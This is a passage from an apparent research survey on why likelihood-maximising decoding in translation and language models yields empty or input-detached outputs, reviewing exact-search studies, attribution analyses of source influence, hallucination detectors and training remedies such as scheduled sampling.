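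Daheim and colleagues also use the average similarity to decide when a system should decline to answer. If the samples have little in common, the model is probably unsure, and a person can take over. This worked well with random samples but failed completely with beam search candidates from a single model, probably because those candidates resemble each other whether or not they are right. The same weakness would affect models that have all learned the same wrong sentence from the same data, because their agreement would look like confidence.

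## Whether a perfectly trained model would still have a bad mode

Researchers who blame the model for bad modes and those who blame the decision rule disagree about what better training could achieve. If a perfectly trained model would always have a good mode, bad modes come from faults in training. Otherwise, even perfect training would not guarantee that a thorough search returns good text.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel argue in *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) that even a perfect model could have a bad mode. They count a model as perfect if it matches the process that produced the training data, including its mistakes, rather than simply memorising the individual examples.

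### How a rare target becomes the mode

Suppose that, for some source, one target in 1,000 is empty and the rest are spread evenly over 10,000 good sentences. A perfect model gives the empty output a probability of 0.001 and each good sentence about 0.0001. The empty output is then ten times as probable as any single good sentence, even though 99.9% of random samples are good.

More generally, let e be the share of bad targets, spread evenly over N_bad different outputs. The good targets are spread evenly over N_good outputs. The mode is bad if

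e / N_bad > (1 − e) / N_good

Solving for e gives

e > N_bad / (N_bad + N_good)

With 10 bad outputs and 20 good translations, bad targets must make up more than a third of the data for a bad output to be the most likely one. A scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, in which case 10 bad outputs need only a share of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. Yoshida and colleagues call these bad targets low-entropy distractors because their small share of the probability falls on very few texts.

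Real translations are not equally common, so a bad output is the mode only if it is more probable than the most common good translation. If that translation makes up 1% of the good targets, the condition is the same as for 100 equally common translations. The risk is greater for long sources because each additional choice of wording splits the probability among more translations.

The same condition determines when an unrelated sentence could become the mode. Suppose that 5% of targets belong to some other source, and that one copyright notice makes up one in 10,000 of these. The notice has a probability of 0.000005 for any source. If the correct translations share the remaining 95% equally, the notice outranks all of them once there are more than 190,000. Eighteen independent choices between two wordings are enough to produce that many. If the wrong targets are all different, as in Khayrallah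 and Koehn's shuffled pairs, N_bad is much larger and the risk much smaller.

Other kinds of noise degrade samples but not the mode. If writers misspell one word in ten at random, almost every sampled 100-word story contains errors, but the most probable story has none.

### The modes of real models

Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on a Chinese–English translation system and found that the mode was empty for 57.7% of sources. As sources got longer, the empty output became less probable on average but was the mode more often. We would expect this from the argument if the number of good translations grows faster than the probability of the empty output falls.

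They also searched for the modes of LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and of Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. Out of 1,000 instructions, the mode was empty for 70.7% with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. Some non-empty modes were also useless. LLaMA's often repeated the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's was a placeholder meaning "no output", which it presumably learned from its training data.

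To find likely outputs other than the empty modes, the researchers searched for the most probable output of each exact length, up to 12 tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty output had a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable four-token output was "Four people died". The most probable twelve-token output, with a log-probability of −9.60, was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people".

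These length-conditional modes were nearly always fluent and relevant when given enough tokens. They weren't always correct. For example, a request to leave one's parents in the speaker's care became "Leave it to me to trust my parents." The finding is good evidence against the idea that very probable text is generally bad. But it covers only short outputs, and the test sentences came from the news, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar source sentences.

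A test on cleaner data suggests that bad training targets aren't the full explanation. Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write the last sentence of a short story, and its mode was empty for 28.71% of 1,571 stories. The empty output had an average probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000, higher than in translation, even though the story data are much cleaner. They call this model error and suspect that fine-tuning didn't completely replace what GPT-2 had learned earlier about where texts end.

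So a perfect model can have a bad mode, but real models may have bad modes for other reasons. Eikema (2024) makes a similar objection in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, citing the experiment by Shi, Xiao and Knight in which empty outputs scored highly even though the training data contained none.

### Searching under a condition

If good outputs lie just below a few bad ones, a search could exclude the bad ones and keep looking for high probability. Yoshida and colleagues do this by searching for the most probable output that has some property a, such as a certain length. Their conditional beam search ranks each prefix by

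log P(y_1 … y_t | x) + log P(a | y_1 … y_t, x)

The second term is the probability that the finished output will have the property *a*, which a separately trained classifier estimates from the prefix. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem, because conditioning on *a* multiplies each token's probability by the probability of *a* after that token, divided by the probability of *a* before it. When these ratios are multiplied along the prefix, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator, which is the same for every candidate. The classifier's estimate therefore enters the score only once, so its errors don't build up from token to token.

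The researchers compared conditional search with an ordinary beam search that they forced to stop at a chosen length. With a beam of 5 and outputs as long as the reference, conditional search found the more probable translation 62.5% of the time and ordinary search 26.4%. Conditional search also scored higher on BLEURT, 63.9 against 59.9, while BLEU was almost the same. Ordinary search often reached the length limit mid-sentence. A practical system would have to predict the length, because it has no reference.

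For LLaMA-7B, the output was conditioned on a high score from a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. Human raters preferred the conditional output for 55.0% of instructions and the ordinary one for 30.5%. But this classifier had learned to recognise good answers in general, so the result doesn't show that excluding a few bad outputs is enough. *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's doctoral thesis, uses two classifiers, one for whether an answer is complete and one for whether it is irrelevant. The second directly targets outputs unrelated to the input, which a length condition can't do.

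### Tasks with fewer acceptable answers

If the number of good outputs matters, bad modes should be rarer in tasks that have fewer of them. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammar correction, using Transformers of the same design for both and no label smoothing.

They measured the ambiguity of each source by how much its human references differed. For every pair of references, they counted the edits needed to turn one into the other, then divided the average by the average reference length. Translations differed much more than corrections did, and the two tasks also behaved differently in search:

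| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Quality as the beam widens | Peaks at a beam of 4, then drops sharply | Levels off after a beam of 10 |
| Sentences for which beam search misses the mode | Over 20%, even with a beam of 500 | None with beams above 10 |
| Sentences for which exact search needs at most 1,000 runs of the network | About 50% | Nearly all |

The most probable correction had 40% of the total probability on average. In translation, even 1,000 candidates together rarely had half of the total probability. Within each task, among sentences of similar length, those with more varied references also had more search errors and flatter distributions, although the correlation with search errors was weak.

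Grammar correction differs from translation in other ways that make bad modes less likely. The output is about as long as the input, so the model can easily predict where to stop, and an unchanged copy of the source is often nearly right. The comparison also can't separate the effects of bad data from those of model error. When the probability is spread over many good outputs, a small amount of either is enough to make a bad output the most likely one.

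In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) trained an English–German system in several ways. The mode was empty for 64.70% of sentences with ordinary training, 34.85% without label smoothing, and 0.93% with machine translations of the training sources added. Machine translations tend to vary less than human ones, so the drop to 0.93% fits the argument about the number of good outputs. The machine translations may also have helped by replacing some bad targets with better ones.

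A model whose empty modes have been removed can still rank its outputs poorly. Yan and colleagues compared the model's ranking of its ten most probable outputs for each source with COMET's ranking. Agreement was close to chance for these outputs, but clearly better than chance for random samples. The model's probabilities apparently separated good translations from bad ones in general, but not among its most probable outputs. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because the top candidates can be so similar that their order hardly matters.

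### A model that has nearly memorised its data

In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Curse and Search Errors with Model Errors* (2023), He, Sun and colleagues tried to reduce model error by testing a system on its own training sentences. They trained it without label smoothing or dropout, a technique that limits memorisation, until it predicted about 95% of the training tokens correctly. They then ran exact search with this system on 2,000 of those sentences, and with a normally trained system on unseen text. The searches took nearly 100 days on one graphics processor, and some of those on unseen sentences never finished.

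| Sentences | BLEU, beam of 5 | BLEU, exact search |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen, English to German | 30.5 | 27.3 |
| Unseen, German to English | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| Training, English to German | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| Training, German to English | 60.2 | 58.5 |

Exact search was still worse on the training sentences, though by less. Empty outputs can't be the reason, because the researchers required every output to be at least a quarter as long as its source.

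Most references also scored lower than the beam search output, even on the training data. One reference differed from the output only by having "in" instead of "of", yet its log-probability was −6.94, against −2.41 for the output. Much as Sountsov and Sarawagi do for length bias, He and colleagues explain that training compares two outputs at the token where they diverge, but not on the tokens that follow.

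The experiment still doesn't show what a perfect model would do. If errors were independent, a model that got 95% of tokens right would get a whole 30-token sentence right only 21% of the time. A model that had fully memorised the data would give almost all the probability to the reference for any source that occurred once, so exact search would return it.

He and colleagues also counted the translations that changed when they widened the beam from 5 to 100. On familiar English–German text, 530 of 3,004 translations got worse by BLEU and 506 got better. On unfamiliar medical text, 486 of 1,267 got worse and 347 got better. Widening the beam changed a much larger share of the unfamiliar sentences, and more often for the worse. The researchers didn't count how many of the new translations were unrelated to their sources.

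### Where the best outputs get lost

Nobody knows the true probability of a sentence in real language, so it is hard to tell whether a bad mode comes from the data or the training. Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, avoided this problem by inventing a language with seven tokens and a maximum length of ten. It has about 12 million possible sequences, few enough to compute the probability of each one.

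They compared the most probable sequences at four stages: the true language, a sample of it, a model trained on the sample, and the output of a decoding method. If p is an earlier stage and q a later one, the mode recovery cost is

O_k(p‖q) = the smallest k′ for which the top k′ sequences of q include the top k of p

The cost is 200 if the 200 most probable sequences in the true language are also the model's top 200, and 50,000 if the lowest-ranked of them is 50,000th in the model's ranking.

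The best sequences were already hard to recover from a sample of 500,000. They were even harder to recover from the trained model when the language mixed regular patterns with random exceptions, which the researchers consider closest to real data. For that language, beam search with a beam of 500 also missed some of the model's own top sequences. But when a network similar to the model had generated the language, the best sequences were sometimes easier to recover from the trained model than from the sample, so good training can correct some of the gaps in a sample. The invented language has no sources, so the experiment can't produce outputs unrelated to a source.

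Eikema thinks the main difficulty is generalisation. Most sources occur only once in the training data, and to predict anything for a new one, a network has to treat different contexts as similar and pool the words that followed them. Eikema's example contexts include "He painted the old", "He repaired the old" and "The kite soared high in the". Pooling the first two is sensible, since "house", "fence" or "barn" could follow either. Pooling them with the third would give "sky" some probability after "He painted the old".

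When such errors combine over a whole output, the most probable output is not guaranteed to be good. Eikema accepts that good modes are possible, as grammar correction shows, but doesn't expect them for unseen input in harder tasks. Eikema reports no experiments, but suggests that researchers look for this pooling inside trained networks. The idea could help explain why models produce unrelated output when the input is unfamiliar, since a network that treats a legal sentence like a medical one would continue it with medical wording.

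### Selecting for small scoring errors

A wide search could also produce bad outputs without bad data or any general bias in the model. Suppose the model's log-probability for each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and is too high as often as too low. Among ten equally bad outputs, the most overrated one scores about 1.5 too high on average. Among a million, it scores nearly 5 too high, which makes it more than 100 times as probable as it should be. Searching for the highest score favours such overrated outputs, while a random sample will rarely contain one.

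Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse a pool of n candidates of which one is correct. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and the correct candidate's quality is higher by Δ. The noise raises the best score among the wrong candidates by roughly σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

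n = 1 + e^(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 8 candidates when the quality gap is 2σ and about 91 when it is 3σ, so a slightly more accurate score allows a much wider search.

The formula assumes that only one candidate is correct, however large the pool. If a fixed share of the candidates were correct and the noise affected all of them equally, a larger pool would make the top candidate more likely to be correct. Wide beams in translation may be closer to the case Dalal and colleagues analyse. Cohen and Beck found that most of the unusual starts that very wide beams added led to worse translations.

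Averaging the probabilities of separately trained models could help distinguish bad modes caused by scoring errors from those caused by rare bad targets in the training data. If the errors are independent, each model would give too much probability to different outputs, so averaging should remove many of the bad modes. But models trained on the same data would all learn the same bad targets, and averaging wouldn't remove them.

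### Wider beams in reasoning models

Dalal and colleagues tested their analysis on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 5,975 questions in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. Their search works on reasoning steps, each about a paragraph long, instead of single tokens. With a beam of k, it samples k continuations of each of the k partial solutions and keeps the best k of the resulting k².

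They compared two ways of scoring the candidates. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable the text is per token, so choosing the lowest perplexity resembles searching for high length-normalised likelihood. A process reward model is a separate network trained to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Model | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Reward model, k = 1 | Reward model, k = 4 |
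|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The same search helped with one score and had no effect, or did harm, with the other. The losses for Llama and Mistral are uncertain because the standard errors at k = 4 were about 3 points. In one subject, the two best candidates differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of the choices based on perplexity, so a small error could often have decided between them. Perplexity might also consistently favour some kinds of wrong answer, which would do harm even without random noise.

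In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found a similar pattern in larger open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Wider beams lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam was wider than 2. The paper doesn't specify whether the beam held tokens or whole reasoning steps.

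Both papers measure whether the final answer is correct. Their results show that searching for probable text can make even recent models less accurate, but not that wider beams made the models ignore their input, because a model can reason about the right question and still answer it wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues also tried majority voting, which samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer. It beat beam search in 24 of 28 comparisons across seven models, tied in two and lost in two, though some of the test sets were small.

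## Whether the network stops using the input

Several of the explanations so far assume that the model produces text unrelated to the input because it makes little use of the source. A wrong first word does lasting damage only if the model then follows the prefix instead of the source. Subtracting the probability of common text helps only if the wrong output depends little on the source.

If a network ignored the source completely, searching for its most probable output would return the same sentence for every input. Real detached outputs vary, and many share a word or a topic with their source, so the source must have some effect. It may affect the output less than usual, or as much as usual but in the wrong way.

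### How the source reaches the output

Early sequence-to-sequence models compressed the whole source into one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Attention, introduced in 2014, gives the network access to a separate vector e_i for each source token. At step t, the network computes a weight α_t,i for every source token and adds up the vectors in those proportions:

c_t = Σ_i α_t,i e_i

The weights are positive and add up to one. Attention greatly improved the translation of long sentences, which a single vector had represented poorly.

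In an encoder-decoder Transformer, each decoder layer reads the prefix through self-attention and the source through cross-attention, then adds the two results. The cross-attention weights always add to one, even when the vectors they weight contribute almost nothing to the combined result. High attention to a source token is therefore weak evidence that the token influenced the output.

### Small changes to the input

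Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, inserted one extra token into sentences that a recurrent system had translated well. They counted the new translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no words with the old one. An undated blog summary of the paper, *Hallucination*, reports that this method produced hallucinations for 73% of German–English test sentences with greedy search and 48% with beam search. Beam search reduced hallucinations in this test, but on Wang and Sennrich's unfamiliar texts it produced more outputs unrelated to the input than greedy search did. The best remedy was to add similarly altered sentences to the training data.

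Rare tokens can have the same effect. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (Tang, Fomicheva and Specia, 2022) studied a Romanian–English system trained on noisy data. The system translated a sentence about a journalist founding a periodical as a line about a subparagraph of an EU directive. Sources with at least one token outside the vocabulary had the worst translations. When the researchers inserted an unknown token into 200 sentences that the system had translated well, quality dropped sharply, especially if the token came early. Inserting a common Romanian word in the same position lowered quality much less.

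The source clearly affects the output in these experiments, since changing one source token changes the whole translation. The experiments show that the network can translate badly when the source is odd.

The 2018 paper also reported unusual attention during these failures. According to Voita, Sennrich and Titov in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, almost all the attention weight fell on uninformative source tokens, such as the end token and punctuation. Many researchers took this as a sign that the network had stopped using the source.

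### Dividing a prediction between source and prefix

Voita and colleagues measured the source's influence more directly with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the score of the token the model ranks highest and works backwards through the network. At each layer, it divides the relevance R_j of a unit j among the units that feed into it. Leaving out a constant term, the share that goes to unit i is

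R_(i←j) = R_j × z⁺_ij / Σ_i z⁺_ij

Here z⁺_ij is the amount that unit i adds to unit j, or zero if it subtracts. If three units contribute 3, 1 and −2, they receive 75%, 25% and none of the relevance. No relevance appears or disappears along the way, so after scaling the total to one, every prediction satisfies

R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

The first token has no prefix, so its source share is one by definition.

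Voita and colleagues applied this to English–French Transformers and averaged the results across 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the output grew and dropped sharply at the end token. This decline is normal in good translations too, because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words remain and puts more grammatical constraints on the next word.

They then gave the model the beginning of an unrelated sentence as its prefix. Even a one-token prefix of this kind sharply reduced the source share at every later position. The model used the source more when it continued its own prefixes than when it continued prefixes from human references, probably because its own translations are simpler.

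MRT, which trains a model on its own translations, raised the source share with both kinds of prefix. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during ordinary training did too. The second result comes closer to isolating the effect of the prefix, because random replacement keeps the usual per-token loss. It supports the idea that training on perfect prefixes teaches a model to rely on them. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, also relied more on the source.

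These experiments don't show that real detached outputs have a low source share. The researchers forced the unrelated prefixes on the model, which might never have produced them itself.

### Detached outputs that still depend on the source

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, applied the same method to outputs that a model had produced freely. They misspelled words, capitalised words or inserted a token in English sources, then translated the altered sources into Chinese with a beam of 4. They kept 2,200 cases in which the original translation was good and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. In one case, after a few words were misspelled, the model translated a passage about Republicans living abroad as a notice about administrators' right to delete comments.

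The source share was slightly higher in the detached outputs than in the good ones, by about 0.1. The end token made up about the same proportion of the source contribution in both, at 10.8% against 11.2%, so the network was not simply relying on an uninformative token.

The detached outputs also drew on fewer source tokens, mostly near the start of the sentence, and used the same ones at almost every step. In a good translation, the contribution moves through the source as the output progresses.

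Xu and colleagues tested whether this pattern occurs without deliberate disturbance. They trained a small classifier on the disturbed examples and applied it to ordinary translations of unfamiliar text, after bilingual annotators had labelled the translations. The measure of performance is AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random detached output as more suspicious than a random other output, which is 50% for guessing.

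| Detector | German to English, legal text | English to Chinese, talks |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| Same, without the measure of change between steps | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| Attention weights | 70.1% | 68.6% |
| Model's own probability | 37.7% | 49.8% |

The fixed pattern was the most informative feature. The classifier missed some outputs where the model mistranslated a long stretch of rare words, so not every detached output has the pattern.

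The last row matters because likelihood-maximising decoding searches for probable text. Guerreiro and colleagues had found low probability to be a good warning sign of detached output, but on the legal text, detached outputs tended to be more probable than the others. Xu and colleagues observed that a detached output can score well if it consists of common words, while a faithful one with rare words can score badly.

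### Outputs that detach without interference

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, another way to divide credit for a prediction among the source and prefix tokens. Each layer's output is a sum of vectors, one for each of the layer's inputs. ALTI+ gives an input a larger share the closer its vector is to that sum, then combines the shares across layers to trace influence back to the tokens.

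Inserting an unknown token into the prefix made the model largely ignore the source and produce output detached from it. This agrees with Voita and colleagues' result for random prefixes. The source share was also unusually low when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, languages with little training data.

ALTI+ also gives a different interpretation of attention to the end token. The more weight the network put on that token, the more of the layer's output came from the prefix. The network apparently attends to the end token when the next word doesn't depend on the source, which also happens in correct translations.

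Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, used ALTI+ on the German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected and labelled. The sources and prefixes had not been altered. A low source share identified fully detached outputs with an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 93.5% for the model's log-probability. With thresholds set to catch 90% of these outputs, 67% of the translations flagged by source share were fully detached, compared with 31% of those flagged by log-probability.

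The source share was only about as good as log-probability at detecting hallucinations overall. Strongly detached outputs fell into two groups, one with source shares like those of fully detached outputs and one with shares like those of ordinary errors. Weak use of the source therefore fits the most extreme cases best.

Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk (2026), in *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization*, measured cross-attention for the same translations in each of the six decoder layers. They compared attention distributions by how far attention weight would have to move to turn one into another. Attention in hallucinations was more concentrated than in correct translations and moved about a third less between steps. In fully detached outputs, nearly the same source position received the most attention at every step. This pattern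 alone identified fully detached outputs with an AUC of 95.7%, but it identified repetitive outputs no better than chance.

The signal hardly carried over to summarisation, where it classified about 57% of summaries correctly, with faithful and unfaithful ones weighted equally. Onyshchuk and colleagues say this is because a summariser can attend to the right sentence and still misstate it.

The measurements disagree about how much influence the source has:

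| Paper | How the outputs became detached | Total source influence | Influence or attention within the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Unrelated prefix, imposed | Much lower | Spread out |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Unknown token in the prefix | Much lower | Not compared |
| Xu and colleagues | Disturbed source | Slightly higher | Few tokens, nearly fixed |
| Dale and colleagues | No interference | Lower if fully detached | Not compared |
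| Onyshchuk and colleagues | No interference | Not measured | Few tokens, nearly fixed |
| Tang and colleagues | No interference, very poor translations | Not measured | Spread out |

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies examine different failures. A wrong prefix can make the model rely less on the source, while a strange source can mislead the model even as it continues to influence the output. The methods also differ, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Dale and colleagues ran the other's method on their own outputs. The best-supported finding for real detached outputs is that the network keeps drawing on the same part of the source, regardless of how much the source contributes in total.

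### Which parts of the network are affected

Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, looked for where the network loses information about the source. They froze an English–German Transformer and trained a simple classifier to predict each word of the reference translation from the network's internal state at a given layer. They compared the full set of 7,883 sentences from talks with 652 whose translations had almost no overlap with the reference.

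| Where the classifier reads | All sentences | Suspected hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Source embeddings | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| Last encoder layer | 43.4% | 31.5% |
| Last decoder layer | 68.0% | 55.3% |
| Last decoder layer, without its cross-attention | 5.4% | 4.6% |

Embeddings are the vectors that represent the source tokens before the network considers their context. Most of the gap is already present in the embeddings, which suggests that the network represents the words themselves poorly. That would fit Tang and colleagues' finding about unknown tokens and explain why unfamiliar text causes so much trouble.

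Yan and colleagues also conclude that cross-attention is the most affected part of the decoder, because the gap almost disappears without it. This inference is weak because accuracy without cross-attention is so low for both groups that there is little room for a gap.

Part of the gap at the embeddings could also come from how the sentences were selected, rather than from a failure to represent the source. A correct but free translation can have no overlap with the reference too, and an unusual reference is hard to predict at any layer.

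### What attribution can show about causes

Attribution methods score how much each input token influences the output, but Tang and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth to check these scores against. Voita and colleagues use a rule that gives no relevance to inputs that lower a score, so a source word gets no relevance for ruling out a wrong translation. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI+ stops before the step that turns the network's final state into token probabilities, so it can't explain why one word got a higher probability than another.

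The source share is also relative, so it falls when the prefix starts to matter more, even if the source has the same effect as before. A high share doesn't mean that the network used the source correctly, as Xu and colleagues' examples show.

Even an accurate measurement doesn't show whether weak use of the source causes a wrong start or results from one. The experiments with imposed prefixes show that a wrong start can weaken the use of the source, because the researchers changed only the prefix and the source share fell. Both problems could also arise because the network represents unfamiliar words badly.

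Sennrich and colleagues' comparison with a random source is a more direct test and doesn't require attribution. Its results suggest that many of the worst outputs depended little on their sources.

None of these experiments compared the source's influence at different beam sizes, so it is unknown whether the extra detached outputs that a wide beam produces depend less on their source than detached outputs from greedy search do.

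### Designs that strengthen the source

**Coverage** keeps a running total of the attention each source token has received. The network can use this total to direct attention towards tokens it has neglected, which helps translation systems avoid skipping or repeating phrases. The search can use it too. Google's 2016 translation system added a term to its beam search score:

β Σ_i log min(1, Σ_t α_t,i)

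A source token lowers the score only if the total attention it receives is less than one. Suppose the source and output both have ten tokens, and one source token gets 90% of the attention at every step while the other nine share the rest equally. Each of those nine receives a total of 0.11, which lowers the output's score by about 4 points of log-probability when β is 0.2. The penalty barely changes the score of a translation that attends to each source token in turn.

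Unlike a length correction, this can reverse the ranking of two outputs of the same length. It also penalises the fixed attention that Onyshchuk and colleagues found. But Tang and colleagues note that skipped and repeated words are not necessarily hallucinations, and attention can move through a source even when the output doesn't convey the source's meaning.

**Context gates** let the network adjust the balance between source and prefix at each step. The network computes a gate z_t with values between 0 and 1, then multiplies the source information by z_t and the prefix information by 1 − z_t. The gate may need to be high for a content word and low for a grammatical ending. Voita and colleagues cite improvements from such gates in both recurrent networks and Transformers. But the gate learns from the same training data as the rest of the network, so it can also learn to give the prefix too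 much weight.

**Reconstruction** adds a second task to training, which is to recover the source from the decoder's internal states s:

log P(y|x) + λ log P(x|s)

The reconstruction term is low if the decoder has dropped part of the source. Using this term improved how fully translations conveyed their sources. The method resembles reranking with a reverse model, except that it reconstructs the source from the decoder's internal states, while a reverse model reads the output text. Those states can contain information about the source that never reaches the text, so a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a faithful translation.

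**Copy mechanisms** let the network take words directly from the source. The probability of a word w is

P(w) = g P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) Σ_(i: x_i = w) α_t,i

where g is the learned probability of generating a word from the vocabulary, and the sum covers the places where w occurs in the source. Summarisation systems gained most, because names and rare words often carry over unchanged. The network learns when to copy during training, unlike the decoding methods for legal text described earlier. Copying can also get a translator past an unknown name, one of the tokens that tend to trigger detached output, but it does little for words that need translating.

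Tang and colleagues instead changed the training loss. They had found that in very poor translations, influence was spread more evenly over the source tokens, so they added a penalty on this spread. They continued training the Romanian–English system with the penalty and, for comparison, without it. On the sources with the worst original translations, the penalty raised BLEU from 10.7 to 24.5. The system now conveyed the main meaning of the sentence about the journalist, though it left out the periodical's name.

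Of the attribution work, this comes closest to a causal experiment, because it involves changing how the network uses the source and measuring the effect. But BLEU also rose from 35.3 to 44.9 on sources that the system had already translated well, so the penalty's effect wasn't specific to detached outputs. The researchers also had no reference translations, so they used Google Translate to turn the English back into Romanian and compared the result with the source.

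The penalty also rewards concentration, which both Xu and colleagues and Onyshchuk and colleagues associate with output detached from the input. A network could keep the penalty low by focusing on one source token throughout, but translation requires the focus to move to the right word at each step.

### Language models with a single attention

Decoder-only language models have no separate cross-attention. The same attention divides its weight between the source and the prefix, which grows with every output token. If all tokens received equal weight, a source of 20 tokens would have 80% of the total after 5 output tokens and 25% after 60.

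*Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) uses the term attention degeneration for a model's loss of sensitivity to the source as it generates more text, and proves that an upper limit on this sensitivity falls with each step. In its experiments, unsupported content became more common later in the output, and adding a component called partial attention reduced it. However, a trained model's sensitivity may start well below the limit and fall little. Earlier mistakes in the output could also explain the increase in unsupported content. *Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) also tries to make LLM translations more faithful by strengthening attention to the source.

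An LLM also has to infer from the prompt that its task is to translate. *Finding the Translation Switch* looks for the internal signals that start this task in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the 2-billion-parameter model, they kept the 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of translation prompts, then selected 45 that pushed the model's internal state in nearly the same direction.

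They then changed the features directly. Switching off the selected features in one late layer raised the failure rate for English-to-Chinese translation by 48 percentage points. Doubling the activity of a single feature lowered the rate from 19.2% to 10.4%. Doubling it also lowered the rates for Japanese, Russian and Arabic by about 13 points each, although the feature was found using only Chinese translations.

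This is stronger causal evidence than attribution provides, but it concerns a different failure. Another language model made the count, which includes empty outputs, refusals and text in the wrong language. Doubling the feature's activity also made the model more likely to write phrases such as "Translation:", which suggests the feature controls whether the model begins to translate. A model that repeats the source or refuses to translate it may still be processing the source correctly.

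The features also helped to choose training examples. Fine-tuning on 20,000 good translations that barely activated the features cut the failure rate to 0.9%, compared with 2.1% for examples chosen by quality alone and 3.6% for random ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on translations, however they were chosen. The small model's features also helped to choose examples for a larger Gemma model, but not for a Llama model.

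## Whether training on whole outputs removes the failure

If the trained model causes the failure, a better training objective should reduce outputs unrelated to the input, even with the same decoder. Minimum risk training (MRT) did so in part, but it changes both the prefixes a model trains on and how training scores its outputs. Other objectives change only one of these.

### Training on the model's own prefixes

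*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) changes only the prefixes used in training. At each position in a training example, scheduled sampling keeps the correct token in the prefix with probability ε and otherwise replaces it with one the model has chosen. The loss is still the usual one for predicting the next token of the reference. The probability ε starts at 1 and falls during training, because an untrained model would fill the prefix with nonsense.

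In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only the model's own tokens from the start of training cut the score to 11.2. Inserting random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so some of the gain came from noise in the prefix.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that even a perfect network with unlimited data would learn the wrong distribution this way. Suppose half the references for a source are "thank you" and half are "many thanks". If the reference is "many thanks" but the model has inserted "thank" as the first word, training still rewards "thanks" as the second. Once all prefixes come from the model, the best strategy is to ignore the prefix and learn only how often each word occurs at each position. The model then gives "you" and "thanks" a probability of 0.5 each as the second word, so "thank thanks" has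 a probability of 0.25.

In translation, paying less attention to the prefix could be an advantage, because the source is still right when the prefix is wrong. Korakakis and Vlachos (2021), in *Improving Scheduled Sampling with Elastic Weight Consolidation for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with the same relevance method that Voita and colleagues used. As the output grew, the source share fell less with scheduled sampling than with ordinary training, whether the prefix was the model's own or unrelated to the source. They also compared German–English translation quality with the model's own prefixes and with correct ones:

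| Training | BLEU, own prefixes | BLEU, correct prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 34.7 | 29.8 |
| Scheduled sampling with protected weights | 35.2 | 33.2 |

Scheduled sampling made the model much worse at continuing a correct prefix, which fits Huszár's objection, but slightly better in normal use. The last row adds a penalty to the loss:

λ Σ_j F_j (θ_j − θ*_j)²

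Here θ*_j is the value of weight j after ordinary training, and F_j estimates how much the model's predictions from correct prefixes depend on that weight. The penalty discourages changes to the weights that most affect those predictions.

Because the per-token loss stays the same, this comes close to the clean test of exposure bias that MRT couldn't provide. It shows that training on imperfect prefixes makes a model rely more on the source. Human adequacy ratings also rose a little, from 4.23 to 4.35 out of 5, and to 4.41 with protected weights. But Korakakis and Vlachos didn't count outputs unrelated to the source, say which decoder they used or compare beam sizes.

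### Penalising unwanted text

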